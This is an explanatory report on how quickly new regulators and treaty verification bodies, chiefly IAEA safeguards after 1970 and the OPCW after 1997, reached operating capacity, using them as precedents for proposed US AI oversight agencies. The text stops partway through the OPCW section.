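# How fast newly created regulatory and verification agencies reached operating capacity

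## What it means for a new agency to be operating

Regulatory agencies are public bodies that supervise an industry, such as nuclear power or consumer lending. Verification agencies are international bodies whose inspectors check that states comply with a treaty, such as the ban on chemical weapons. Governments often set up both kinds quickly after an accident, an attack or a diplomatic breakthrough, and a new agency commonly opens with only part of the staff, rules and equipment it needs. It reaches operating capacity, sometimes years later, when it can carry out its whole legal task.

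The delay bears on current proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Donald Trump in September 2026. By early December, members of Congress were circulating several bills and drafts but had not agreed on their core ideas, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). At least two of the plans involve a new federal agency, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

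Any estimate of how fast a new agency could start has to rely on earlier ones, five of which have long records. The safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work for chemical arms. The other three are American: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders. Other precedents are the inspections in Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013, which began within weeks, and several AI oversight bodies that governments have founded since 2023.

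An agency's ramp-up time is the time from its legal start to a stated milestone, so it depends on the milestone chosen. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975, 100 days after President Gerald Ford signed its founding law. Five years later, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, described the agency's regulation as complacent, calling it "slow, indecisive, and cautious". The NRC's ramp-up time was 100 days if the milestone is opening, and more than five years if it is a favourable GAO assessment.

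### Five milestones

Suppose a country creates an office to license the 400 laboratories on its territory that handle dangerous microbes. The table lists this invented office's dates beside the five milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning | Invented office | Time since legal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal start | The head of state signs the founding law, or the founding treaty enters into force (begins to bind the states that have ratified it) | 1 March 2030 | – |
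| Opening | The agency takes over its powers and begins work | 1 September 2030 | 6 months |
| First output | The agency produces its own first inspection, licence, binding rule or enforcement action | 1 June 2031 | 15 months |
| Full coverage | The agency in fact supervises every firm, site or state that the law covers | 1 December 2034 | 4 years 9 months |
| Tested effectiveness | Audits, covert tests or real events give evidence that the supervision finds what it is meant to find | 1 March 2037 | 7 years |

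The office opens with 25 officials on loan from the health ministry. They post provisional permits to all 400 laboratories before inspecting any of them. The office produces its first output, a set of binding biosafety rules, in June 2031. It grants the first full licence that September, and its inspectors then visit about ten laboratories a month, finishing at the end of 2034. In 2035 auditors plant faults in 30 laboratories, with the owners' consent, and the inspectors miss the faults in 18. The office retrains its staff. When the auditors repeat the test in 2037, the inspectors find the faults in 27 of 30 laboratories.

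A minister could truthfully have announced in September 2030 that the office was at work, but an accident in 2033 could still have happened in a building that no inspector had entered.

Real agencies do not always pass the milestones at such even intervals. One that takes over a predecessor's staff and licence holders may have full coverage, at least on paper, on the day it opens. Others never reach full coverage, because the number of firms grows faster than the number of inspectors or because some states never join the treaty. Tested effectiveness is the hardest milestone to assign a date to, because someone has to run a test and the agency may do badly in it. The date of a damning audit therefore marks when outsiders learned something about the agency, not when it became effective. Operating capacity cannot be observed directly in the record. Full coverage is its nearest visible sign,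 and a good result in a serious test is the best proof. Each case history below ends with its dates for the five milestones, and a later table compares them with the NRC's.

### The steps of setting up

Between its legal start and full coverage, an agency needs money, a head, staff, premises, secure computer systems and rules. Then it takes its first cases, and eventually somebody audits it. These steps overlap, and officials sometimes plan them in detail. The Public Service Commission's *Establishment of the Ministry for Regulation* (2024) sets out such a plan for a small New Zealand ministry whose job is to improve the quality of the government's own regulation. The ministry would exist in law from 1 March 2024, and officials thought October was a realistic goal for a fully staffed team. These are expected dates, since officials wrote the document as advice to the minister before the ministry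 existed.

An agency can be open for months before anyone knows how many people it can hire. On its first day the ministry would have its own budget line and bank account, though another department might still run its payroll. Its longer-term funding had to wait for the annual Budget, and the officials did not expect the minister to know how large his organisation could be until about 1 May.

The head is appointed early, often temporarily. The New Zealand plan put an "Establishment Chief Executive" in charge first and a permanent one in place by July. The US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, had only 60 days after the law passed to start operating. It filled some of its top posts with people the Senate had already confirmed for other jobs, according to Federal News Network's *Creation of DHS, intelligence office a ‘cautionary tale’* (2011).

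A new agency gets its staff by loan, transfer or recruitment. The New Zealand ministry was to start with half a dozen officials on loan, and teams from the Treasury and the business ministry were to follow by May. Inherited staff, who transfer from the bodies that previously did the work, bring experience that a new agency cannot recruit at once. The Commission listed among its main risks that a badly managed transfer could drive experienced people away and make recruitment harder.

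An agency that holds trade secrets or weapons information needs rooms and networks that outsiders cannot enter, which it cannot rent at short notice. Homeland Security absorbed 22 agencies, most of which had their own computer systems, and linking them was still months away when the department started, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Homeland Security Bureaucracy Is Born*. Office space can take much longer. The NRC occupied eight buildings in four locations in September 1980, more than five years after it opened (GAO, *Proposed Interim Consolidation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1980).

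Rules take time because an agency usually has to publish a draft and hear objections before the rules bind anyone. The NRC gives the public at least one chance to comment on each new or revised regulation. Lawmakers differ widely in how much time they allow. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have the Homeland Security Department issue rules within 90 days of enactment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A Senate bill of 2025, in the copy on congress.wiki, gives a cabinet secretary 360 days to send Congress a recommendation for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. The 90-day rules would cover only developers' duty to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, while the recommendation would have to cover the whole field.

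An agency's first cases come after it opens, and the usual management advice builds in a gap between the two. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) advised agency founders to define what "go-live" requires, then start with the basics and leave some capabilities for a later phase. *How Do You Do a Start-Up in the Government?* (2016), the version published in Government Executive, added that leaders should know all their legal authorities, and who is responsible for each, before the agency opens. This is sensible advice for opening on time, but it means that a well-run agency deliberately opens without its full operating capacity, so its opening is not a sign that the rest is in place.

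An audit may never happen unless someone orders it in advance. Congress ordered the NRC's audit in the agency's founding act, with a deadline of 60 months.

### Regulators and verification bodies

The NRC has the full set of a regulator's tools. It writes standards for how nuclear power plants must be built and run, and revises them as it learns more. Nobody may build or operate a plant without a licence, which the NRC decides on after safety and environmental reviews and public hearings. Its inspectors visit on a routine schedule and after incidents or allegations. When they find a violation, the NRC can send a formal notice, impose a civil penalty, or suspend or revoke the licence. Not every regulator has all of these tools; the CFPB, for example, does not license banks. But a regulator acts on firms inside one country and can compel them, as when a plant operator who turns an inspector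 away puts the licence at risk.

States have agreed to give verification bodies much less power than regulators have over firms. Under the treaty, each member declares what it holds and where, such as the kilograms of uranium or tonnes of nerve agent at each site. Inspectors then visit the sites and count and measure what is there to check it against the declaration. Checking whether the state omitted anything is much harder, because the state has not said where any undeclared items are. At every stage the inspectors depend on access that the state grants, through the treaty and in practice through visas, escorts and permission to enter buildings. They cannot fine anybody, and they report to the member governments, which decide what to do.

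A new regulator's authority covers every firm in its field, either at once or on dates fixed by law, whereas a treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, and others may join decades later. So a verification body may have trained inspectors ready to leave but be unable to cover a country because its government has not ratified the treaty or submitted its declaration. Delays by governments therefore account for some of the time a verification body takes to reach its milestones.

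### AI licensing and compute caps

An AI licensing regime forbids training or releasing certain AI models without a regulator's permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it, and gives the risk of a model being stolen or leaked before release as a reason for wanting both. The agency would have to define which models the rule covers, take applications, judge them, monitor licensees, and refuse or revoke licences. Judging applications is the demanding part. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that regulators would need the expertise to decide whether a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough, succeeds. That expertise also goes out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that regulators forecast technical change and build flexible tests, and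 suggests automating tests to limit the cost, if the tests are good enough.

Support for licensing AI has come from industry, research and both political parties. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, both supported licensing before the US Senate, and that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan framework. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would require firms to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases and that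 the bill was unlikely to pass.

Other proposals would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to get permission first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would let Washington block a model's release or use over an imminent risk of grave harm, but only with a judge's approval, as AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported. If models need a licence, they wait until the agency acts, so an unready agency either holds up the industry or approves models it cannot judge. With only an emergency power, models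 go ahead unless the agency acts, so an unready agency misses dangers.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. The computation thresholds in existing bills work differently. The FRONTIER Act covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but it imposes duties on them and does not prohibit the training. To enforce a cap, an agency would have to know where the large concentrations of AI chips are, collect declarations of what their owners run on them, check the declarations, and look for undeclared chips and training runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaches 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so an annual inspector would have to reconstruct the run from records. Within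 one country, the enforcer could be an ordinary regulator with power over data-centre owners. A cap across several countries would need a verification body, which would depend on being given access. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna was calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

The Sanders–Casar bill also shows why a law that relies on a new agency has to name the milestone the agency must reach. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until the new regulator is "up and running" and has established clear rules and model review processes. The pause would therefore end after the agency opens, close to its first output. The agency would not have to supervise every developer by then, and its reviews would not have to be tested to see whether they catch dangerous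 models. A stricter condition would make the pause longer and costlier, while a looser one would leave the decision to reviewers with no track record. In the invented laboratory office, the rules and licence reviews were in place by September 2031, five and a half years before a test showed that its inspectors found most of what they were looking for.

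## IAEA safeguards after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other state that joins promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA had been inspecting reactors since 1962, so it began its treaty work with rules, a budget and some trained inspectors. It still needed more than seven years to bring West Germany and Japan under treaty safeguards. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, which had accepted these safeguards on time, had been running a secret weapons programme for about a decade.

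### Inspections before the treaty

In June 1958 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to do without a safeguards division for now, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) by David Fischer, who held senior posts at the agency from 1957 to 1981. In 1959 the new division had five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors, no budget of its own and nothing to inspect, according to *IAEA safeguards* (1987) by Grumm, a former head of the safeguards department.

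The Board took until January 1961 to approve its first safeguards rules, which covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts thermal, mostly research reactors. A companion document of June 1961 set rules for inspectors. The IAEA had to give at least a week's notice of an ordinary visit and name the inspector. The government could reject the inspector and choose the inspectors' route through the country. The first inspection followed in 1962, when the IAEA checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway.

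The Soviet Union had opposed safeguards but began to support them in 1963. Fischer puts this down mainly to its worries about West Germany's nuclear programme. With both superpowers in favour, the IAEA's Board approved rules for reactors of every size in 1965. It added reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. In a practice exercise in 1967, ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel through a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, and accounted for more than 99.7% of the material. The IAEA held its first training course for inspectors in 1969.

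By June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states covering 82 installations. These agreements applied to particular reactors or shipments of fuel, usually because the exporting country had insisted on checks. The material was fairly easy to check. Jon Jennekens, who later headed the safeguards department, describes it in *IAEA Safeguards* (2010, a reprinted article) as mostly fuel elements for research reactors and small amounts of natural uranium. The treaty extended safeguards to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme, including the powders, liquids and gases inside industrial plants.

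### The model agreement

Each state has to sign a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA, because the treaty does not itself let inspectors into a country. States that had already joined when the treaty took effect had to open negotiations within 180 days, by 1 September 1970, and conclude them within 18 months of starting, or by about the end of February 1972.

The secretariat had prepared by consulting experts since 1967 on how to check a whole national nuclear industry, and by rehearsing a negotiation with Finland, which was eager to sign early. On 11 March 1970, six days after the treaty entered into force, the Director General sent member states a draft agreement for comment. On 6 April the Board set up a Safeguards Committee, open to all members, to advise on the text. The committee first met on 12 June, with 48 states taking part, and finished by 10 March 1971. The Board promptly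 approved the text. Grumm dates the approval to 1970, but Fischer gives a date for each step and is probably right.

The document bears the number INFCIRC/153, from the IAEA's series of information circulars, and it remains the template for treaty agreements. It works in steps:

1. The state sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material and sends the IAEA an initial report of everything it holds.
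2. It gives the IAEA design information on each plant. The two sides then agree a "facility attachment", which includes the number of person-days of routine inspection the plant should receive.
3. Plant operators keep accounts for defined zones, recording what enters and leaves each one, and from time to time stop work to take a physical inventory.
4. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements and use seals and automatic cameras to cover the periods between visits.
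5. The IAEA compares the books with the inventory. Any gap counts as "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors have to find out whether it comes from measurement error or something worse.

The committee's main dispute was over access. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most Eastern European states generally wanted extensive rights for inspectors. Industrial states without nuclear weapons wanted limits. They feared industrial espionage, and their competitors in the weapon states would face no compulsory inspection (Fischer 2007). These states won two concessions that mattered later. Routine inspections would cover only nuclear material at places the state had declared, and inspectors would go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance.

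They lost on two other points. Japan had proposed that the IAEA verify only that a state was operating its accounting system, without checking the system's findings, but the final text let the IAEA make independent measurements. It also let the IAEA ask for a "special inspection" anywhere in the country if it thought the state's information was inadequate. The Board could order a reluctant state to admit the inspectors.

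### The long negotiations with Euratom and Japan

By the end of June 1971 the IAEA was negotiating 29 safeguards agreements. Some states met the treaty's deadline, including Iraq, whose agreement came into force in February 1972. The states with the largest nuclear industries had not yet ratified the treaty, so its deadlines did not bind them.

West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg refused to ratify the treaty until they knew exactly what they would have to accept. All five belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had run its own inspectorate since the late 1950s. The United States had accepted Euratom's inspections in place of IAEA checks on American exports to Western Europe. The five countries' ministers had instructed the negotiators to propose that Euratom apply the safeguards and the IAEA make only spot checks. The IAEA's team did not know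 of this instruction when the talks began. The proposal had no basis in the treaty, and the IAEA would not agree to it.

The compromise let Euratom and the IAEA each apply their own safeguards, with a protocol to coordinate them. At any plant, Euratom's inspectors would spend more days than the IAEA's. Japan was determined not to get worse terms than the Europeans, and it obtained almost the same arrangement on condition that it built a national system as effective and independent as Euratom's. The IAEA's negotiators maintained that these special terms had technical and organisational grounds. Fischer calls that "a convenient fiction", because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the treaty without them.

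The Euratom agreement was ready for signature on 5 April 1973. The five states ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975, but some still had to change their laws before IAEA inspectors could enter their plants, and the agreement came into force only on 21 February 1977. Disputes over important facility attachments continued until March 1979, nine years after the treaty came into force. Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976, and its agreement came into force on 2 December 1977.

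These delays look much shorter when measured from ratification. A state that joins late has 18 months to bring its agreement into force. Japan did so six days before the deadline, and the Euratom states missed it by less than four months. Most of the lost time came before ratification, when the governments were under no obligation and could use their absence from the treaty as leverage in negotiations. Once the treaty was in force, the United States could not legally keep supplying fuel for reactors in the Euratom states unless they accepted IAEA safeguards. This gave them a reason to settle, but they still took five years to ratify.

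### Inspectors and money

The ratifications of 1975 and 1976 brought many reactors and complicated plants under safeguards. The table combines Grumm's figures for 1970, 1980 and 1986 with 1982 figures from a public IAEA booklet (1983), which is also the source of the 1970 budget. A dash marks a figure missing from both sources.

| Year | Staff | Inspectors | Budget (US dollars) | Inspections | Facilities |
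|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 70 | 40 | 1.2 million | 172 | about 84 |
| 1980 | 270 | 120 | 18 million | – | 410 |
| 1982 | – | – | 31 million | almost 1,700 | about 500 |
| 1986 | about 440 | 190 | 38 million | 2,050 | 485 |

The facility counts leave out several hundred minor locations. Inflation and exchange rates account for much of the budget growth. The IAEA estimates that the 31 million dollars of 1982 were worth about 6.3 million in 1970 money, which is still a fivefold real increase.

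The number of facilities grew faster than the number of inspectors in the 1970s, from about two facilities per inspector in 1970 to 3.4 in 1980. By 1986 the ratio had fallen to about 2.6. The material also became more sensitive, as plutonium under safeguards rose from about one tonne in 1970 to about 80 tonnes in 1980, most of it inside used reactor fuel. Grumm writes that hiring and training could not keep pace for a while after the Euratom states and Japan joined.

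Equipment also held the department back. Off-the-shelf instruments were not good enough, so it had to develop its own with help from member states. Improved devices for determining the composition and amount of nuclear material were not ready for field tests until 1980. A data system it had developed between 1971 and 1975 could not handle the volume of reports, and staff had to start on a replacement.

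Governments, as well as money, limited the IAEA's ability to put inspectors in the field. Some refused inspectors of particular nationalities, and others tried to limit how many the IAEA could assign to their territory. The Director General could have referred repeated refusals to the Board, but the secretariat preferred persuasion. This solved some of the problems, but others were still causing difficulties in 1983.

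Grumm, a former head of the department, wrote in 1987 that budget restrictions had stopped its growth "before it could reach the capacity deemed necessary", and that this was still the case. He had an interest in saying that it needed more money, but the IAEA's figures for completed inspections, set out below, support him.

### What the department reported about its goals

The agreements oblige the IAEA to detect "significant quantities" of missing material in good time, but INFCIRC/153 does not put a number on the quantity or the time. Working out these numbers took most of the 1970s. In 1975 the Director General set up an advisory group of experts from member states, and one of its first tasks was to design the annual Safeguards Implementation Report to the Board. The department put its numerical detection goals to the Board in the report for 1977. Each report covers the previous year,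 so the Board saw these goals about eight years after the treaty entered into force.

The department aimed to have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. A significant quantity was 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. The time allowed for detection depended on how fast a state could turn the material into weapon parts, which would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal and about a year for natural uranium.

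Inspectors could meet these goals at a typical reactor by counting the fuel assemblies. The goals were harder to meet at plants that process material in bulk. Measurements there were uncertain by about 1%, which at a plant handling a tonne of plutonium a year would be 10 kilograms, more than a bomb's worth. A full inventory often took longer than the seven to ten days in which a state could have made weapon parts, and operators would rarely stop production for one more than twice a year. The IAEA therefore loosened its targets for some plants. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium it aimed at detection in two to three weeks, and at a few factories handling low-enriched uranium it accepted a goal of up to five significant quantities.

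The department also did far less inspection than the facility attachments specified, completing 39% of the agreed person-days in 1979 and about 54% in 1981. According to the IAEA's booklet, it still met its quantity goals "to a considerable extent" at most of the sensitive plants, and the cuts were made at less sensitive ones. In 1983, fully meeting the goals at every facility was still an "eventual target".

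During the same years the secretariat reported annually that it was reasonable to conclude that all safeguarded material remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. Nobody has shown that conclusion to be wrong for those years, but a department doing half its planned inspections was poorly placed to rule out a diversion, and its reports could not cover material that governments had never declared. The reports went only to member states and the secretariat, though copies often leaked and critics used them selectively against the IAEA.

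In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Pakistan had begun making its own fuel, so inspectors no longer knew how much was going into the reactor there. Both governments eventually accepted extra measures. Neither had joined the treaty, and their safeguards agreements followed the older rules.

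### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969, and in February 1972 the IAEA began checking the fuel of Iraq's research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a larger, French-built reactor there that was not yet running. Israel claimed that Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. In a 1983 booklet, the IAEA replied that Iraq "was abiding by its safeguards obligations" and that the planned inspections would have caught any diversion.

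Iraq's secret weapons programme apparently also began in 1981. Iraq pursued several methods of enriching uranium and worked on a bomb design. The programme employed many thousands of people, and Fischer cites French and other estimates that it would have cost an industrialised country more than 10 billion dollars. The IAEA uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers. On 18 July 1991 the Board found that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, its first such finding against any state.

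Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, the same centre that IAEA inspectors visited. The reactors under safeguards stood at one end of the site, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest. Inspectors' work was limited to the declared buildings. In 1983 the IAEA had written that its inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities and that no state would allow such a search. It thought national intelligence services would probably notice any significant secret plant. For most of a decade, those services either did not notice Iraq's secret work or did not tell the IAEA about it.

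The people who drafted INFCIRC/153 knew that a state might build secret plants. Fischer (IAEA Bulletin, 1997) recalls that staff had speculated about it informally in the 1960s, but regarded finding such plants as a matter for intelligence, which would then trigger special inspections. Before 1991 the IAEA never used its power to inspect an undeclared site in this way. Fischer also blames what he called "mufomania", a preoccupation with material unaccounted for (MUF). Debate in the late 1970s and 1980s centred on whether inspectors could keep accurate accounts at a large German or Japanese reprocessing plant, while the real danger was a separate set of plants with no accounts at all. The IAEA reported that more than 98% of nuclear facilities outside the weapon states were under safeguards at the end of 1982, but that figure could include only facilities it knew about.

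The IAEA's safeguards department had not yet reached operating capacity in 1991, because it could not ensure that safeguards applied to all nuclear material in a state's territory, declared or not, as the standard agreement requires. It had succeeded in the narrower task of checking what Iraq declared, and after the war the declared weapon-usable material was all accounted for.

Even the checks on declared material had a gap. Iraq had enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon, but it was split between two stocks at Tuwaitha, each smaller than a significant quantity. The IAEA based the frequency of inspections on the amount in each reactor, so it inspected only twice a year. In 1995 it emerged that Iraq had planned, during the Gulf War, to seize this uranium just after an inspection and make a single bomb. Fischer calculates that if the IAEA had counted the country's stock as a whole,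 it would have inspected at least four times a year and detected the theft within three months rather than six.

How close Iraq came to a weapon is uncertain. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission dealing with Iraq's other weapons, estimated in 1991 that it could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers examined the captured documents in April 1992 and, according to a press report, thought the first crude weapon was at least three years away.

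### North Korea and the Additional Protocol

In July 1991 the Director General, Hans Blix, told the Board that to find secret plants the IAEA would need information about suspicious sites, including national intelligence; an unequivocal right to visit those sites at short notice; and the backing of the Security Council if a state refused. The existing agreements already provided part of this through the power to make special inspections, so the IAEA could act on Blix's points before it had any new legal text.

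North Korea was the first test. It joined the treaty in December 1985 and was required to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but did so only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. In May it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it said came from a single reprocessing operation in 1990. IAEA laboratory analyses showed that there had been several. The United States supplied satellite images of two buildings that looked like undeclared waste stores. Blix demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the Board found it in breach on 1 April 1993, less than a year after the agreement took effect.

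This is better evidence of an effective inspectorate than anything from the 1980s. The agency discovered through its own measurements that a state had lied, and reported it quickly. But it still depended on American satellites to know where to look, and it could not enter the buildings.

A permanent remedy took longer, almost six years from the finding against Iraq. The IAEA revised its safeguards between 1993 and 1997 in a project called Programme 93+2, and the Board approved the Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must give the IAEA access to more places and more information, including reports on its trade in specified nuclear equipment. The IAEA can then look at the country's nuclear activities as a whole and search for signs of secret ones.

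But the protocol binds only states that accept it, and the IAEA had to negotiate with them one by one, as it had in the 1970s. By the end of 2024, 27 years after the Board's approval, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force and 137 of those also had the protocol, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements therefore still lacked the main remedy for what went wrong in Iraq. For 75 of the states with both in force, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared activity. For another 61, it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

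### Milestone dates

Safeguards coverage under the treaty also remains incomplete. At the end of 1982, 38 of the 118 non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty had no safeguards agreement, though as far as the IAEA knew, none of them had significant nuclear activities. Three treaty states still had no agreement in force at the end of 2024. This long delay matters less if those states have little to inspect, but the treaty requires them to have agreements regardless.

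The opening date is less meaningful for the IAEA than for any other agency in the table, because its safeguards department was already at work. The table uses the day the Board set up the committee to draft the treaty's safeguards.

| Milestone | Date | Time since legal start |
|---|---|---|
| Legal start | 5 March 1970: the treaty enters into force | – |
| Opening | 6 April 1970: the Board sets up the Safeguards Committee | 1 month |
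| First output | By February 1972: the IAEA applies safeguards in Iraq under a treaty agreement | 23 months or less |
| Full coverage | Not reached by the end of 2024; Japan, the last of the large industrial states to join in the 1970s, has an agreement in force from 2 December 1977 | More than 54 years for all treaty states; 7 years 9 months for the large industrial ones |
| Tested effectiveness | 1991: Iraq's secret programme shows that safeguards had failed to find undeclared plants; 1992: laboratory analyses expose North Korea's false declaration | 21 years to the failed test; 22 years to the first partial success |

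## The chemical weapons inspectorate after 1997

Unlike the IAEA's safeguards department, the OPCW had no record of inspections when its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, entered into force on 29 April 1997. The OPCW came into being with the convention, and by June its inspectors were visiting American plants that destroy nerve gas. The convention forbids its members to make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and gave them ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible five-year extension. It also opens the civilian chemical industry to inspection, because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. The OPCW covered the declared weapons sites quickly, but almost seven years after it opened, its inspectors had visited fewer than a tenth of the declared industrial sites.

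### Four years of preparation

Governments signed the convention in January 1993. It was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, and GAO's March 1994 report *Arms Control* gave January 1995 as the earliest possible date. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force in April 1997. In the meantime, the signatories ran a Preparatory Commission in The Hague, with a provisional secretariat, to have an inspectorate ready by then. Slow ratification gave the commission more than two extra years to prepare.

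The commission's expert groups listed what inspectors should do at each type of site, and its delegates negotiated rules on safety, confidentiality and visas. The secretariat bought instruments, tested laboratories that wanted to analyse samples, and installed a computer system for members' declarations.

Inspectors trained before the OPCW existed, in a 20-week course that was held at 24 locations in 14 countries and ended with a trial inspection. Of the 135 people who finished it, the OPCW hired 111 as soon as the convention entered into force. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) lists them as 42 industrial chemists and production technologists, 29 munitions specialists, 17 analytical chemists, 14 experts in production logistics and nine medical staff. The other 24 trainees came from countries that had not yet ratified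 the convention, and the OPCW hired 14 of them later in 1997.

The member states held their first conference in May 1997 and adopted more than 75 decisions in under three weeks. Kelle (1997), in *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, points out that most of these needed only the delegates' approval, because the Preparatory Commission had spent four years negotiating the texts. The first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office on 13 May.

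The four years had settled much less where governments disagreed. India held up the list of approved inspection equipment until the last day because it wanted every instrument to be commercially available to members. Without a list, a host government could have refused any instrument. Under the compromise, members may examine equipment in advance, and a state that has not had the chance to do so can refuse it.

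The conference left 24 issues open. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Session of the Conference* (1997), the conference agreed on detailed inspection procedures for plants that destroy weapons, but not for weapons factories, weapons stores or civilian chemical plants. Inspectors began work anyway, using a training manual based on the expert groups' lists, some of which the members never formally adopted. The OPCW did not issue a full inspection manual until January 2001.

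### The first eight months

At the end of May 1997 the OPCW's spokesmen called it fully operational, Leklem reported in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* (Arms Control Today). According to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), its inspectors had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 states by 31 December 1997, which took 7,565 inspector days (one inspector on site for one day).

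The staff doubled to 350 over the same period. The OPCW seems to have counted from before the inspectors joined, since Leklem's total for May was already 303, made up of 165 staff and 138 inspectors. The inspectors had little slack, averaging 68 days on site in seven months. That is equivalent to 117 a year, and the OPCW's health and safety branch recommended 120.

The United States accounted for 77.3% of the inspector days. It was the only member that destroyed chemical weapons in 1997, and the OPCW kept teams permanently at three American destruction plants. The OPCW attributed this permanent presence mainly to the layout of the plants and a lack of experience. Monitoring the destruction took 61.4% of all inspector days. Inspectors watched the United States destroy 735 tonnes of nerve agent and weapon components, about 2% of its declared stockpile.

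The OPCW met the convention's deadline for first visits to all 34 former weapons factories that members had declared. By 11 November its inspectors had also visited 26 weapons stores and all 24 declared sites that handled Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous category. They turned to civilian industry last, and in mid-November began visiting plants that worked with Schedule 2 chemicals, which have both military and peaceful uses. By the end of the year they had visited four of the 108 such plants open to inspection.

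Russia held the world's largest stockpile, 40,000 tonnes, but attended the May conference only as an observer and joined late in the year. By December, members had declared 33 storage sites, and inspectors had visited all but seven. Those seven were probably Russia's, since it kept its weapons at seven sites. Bustani told Leklem (1998), in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*, that by mid-February 1998 inspectors had made first visits to all the weapons-related sites declared by the original members.

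These visits were less thorough than the OPCW had planned. Inspectors brought no analytical instruments to any inspection in 1997. At weapons sites they used the host's equipment or watched the host's staff analyse samples, and they took no samples at the industrial sites. Host governments restricted the use of approved equipment during 37 of the inspections. The inspectors still found mistakes, including unlisted equipment at declared sites and toxic agent that a state had drained from declared weapons without reporting it. They were checking only declared sites, which the IAEA had also done fairly well in Iraq.

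### Late declarations and unspent money

Members' first declarations were due 30 days after the convention entered into force. Only 31 of the 87 members (36%) met the deadline. By 31 December, membership had grown to 105 and 73 members (about 70%) had declared, but many of the declarations were incomplete. Twelve governments asked to see what others had declared. Two of them, Pakistan and the United States, admitted that their own declarations were missing or incomplete.

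In the declarations it did receive, the OPCW could not reconcile the exporting and importing countries' figures for about nine in ten transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals. The same was true of Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities.

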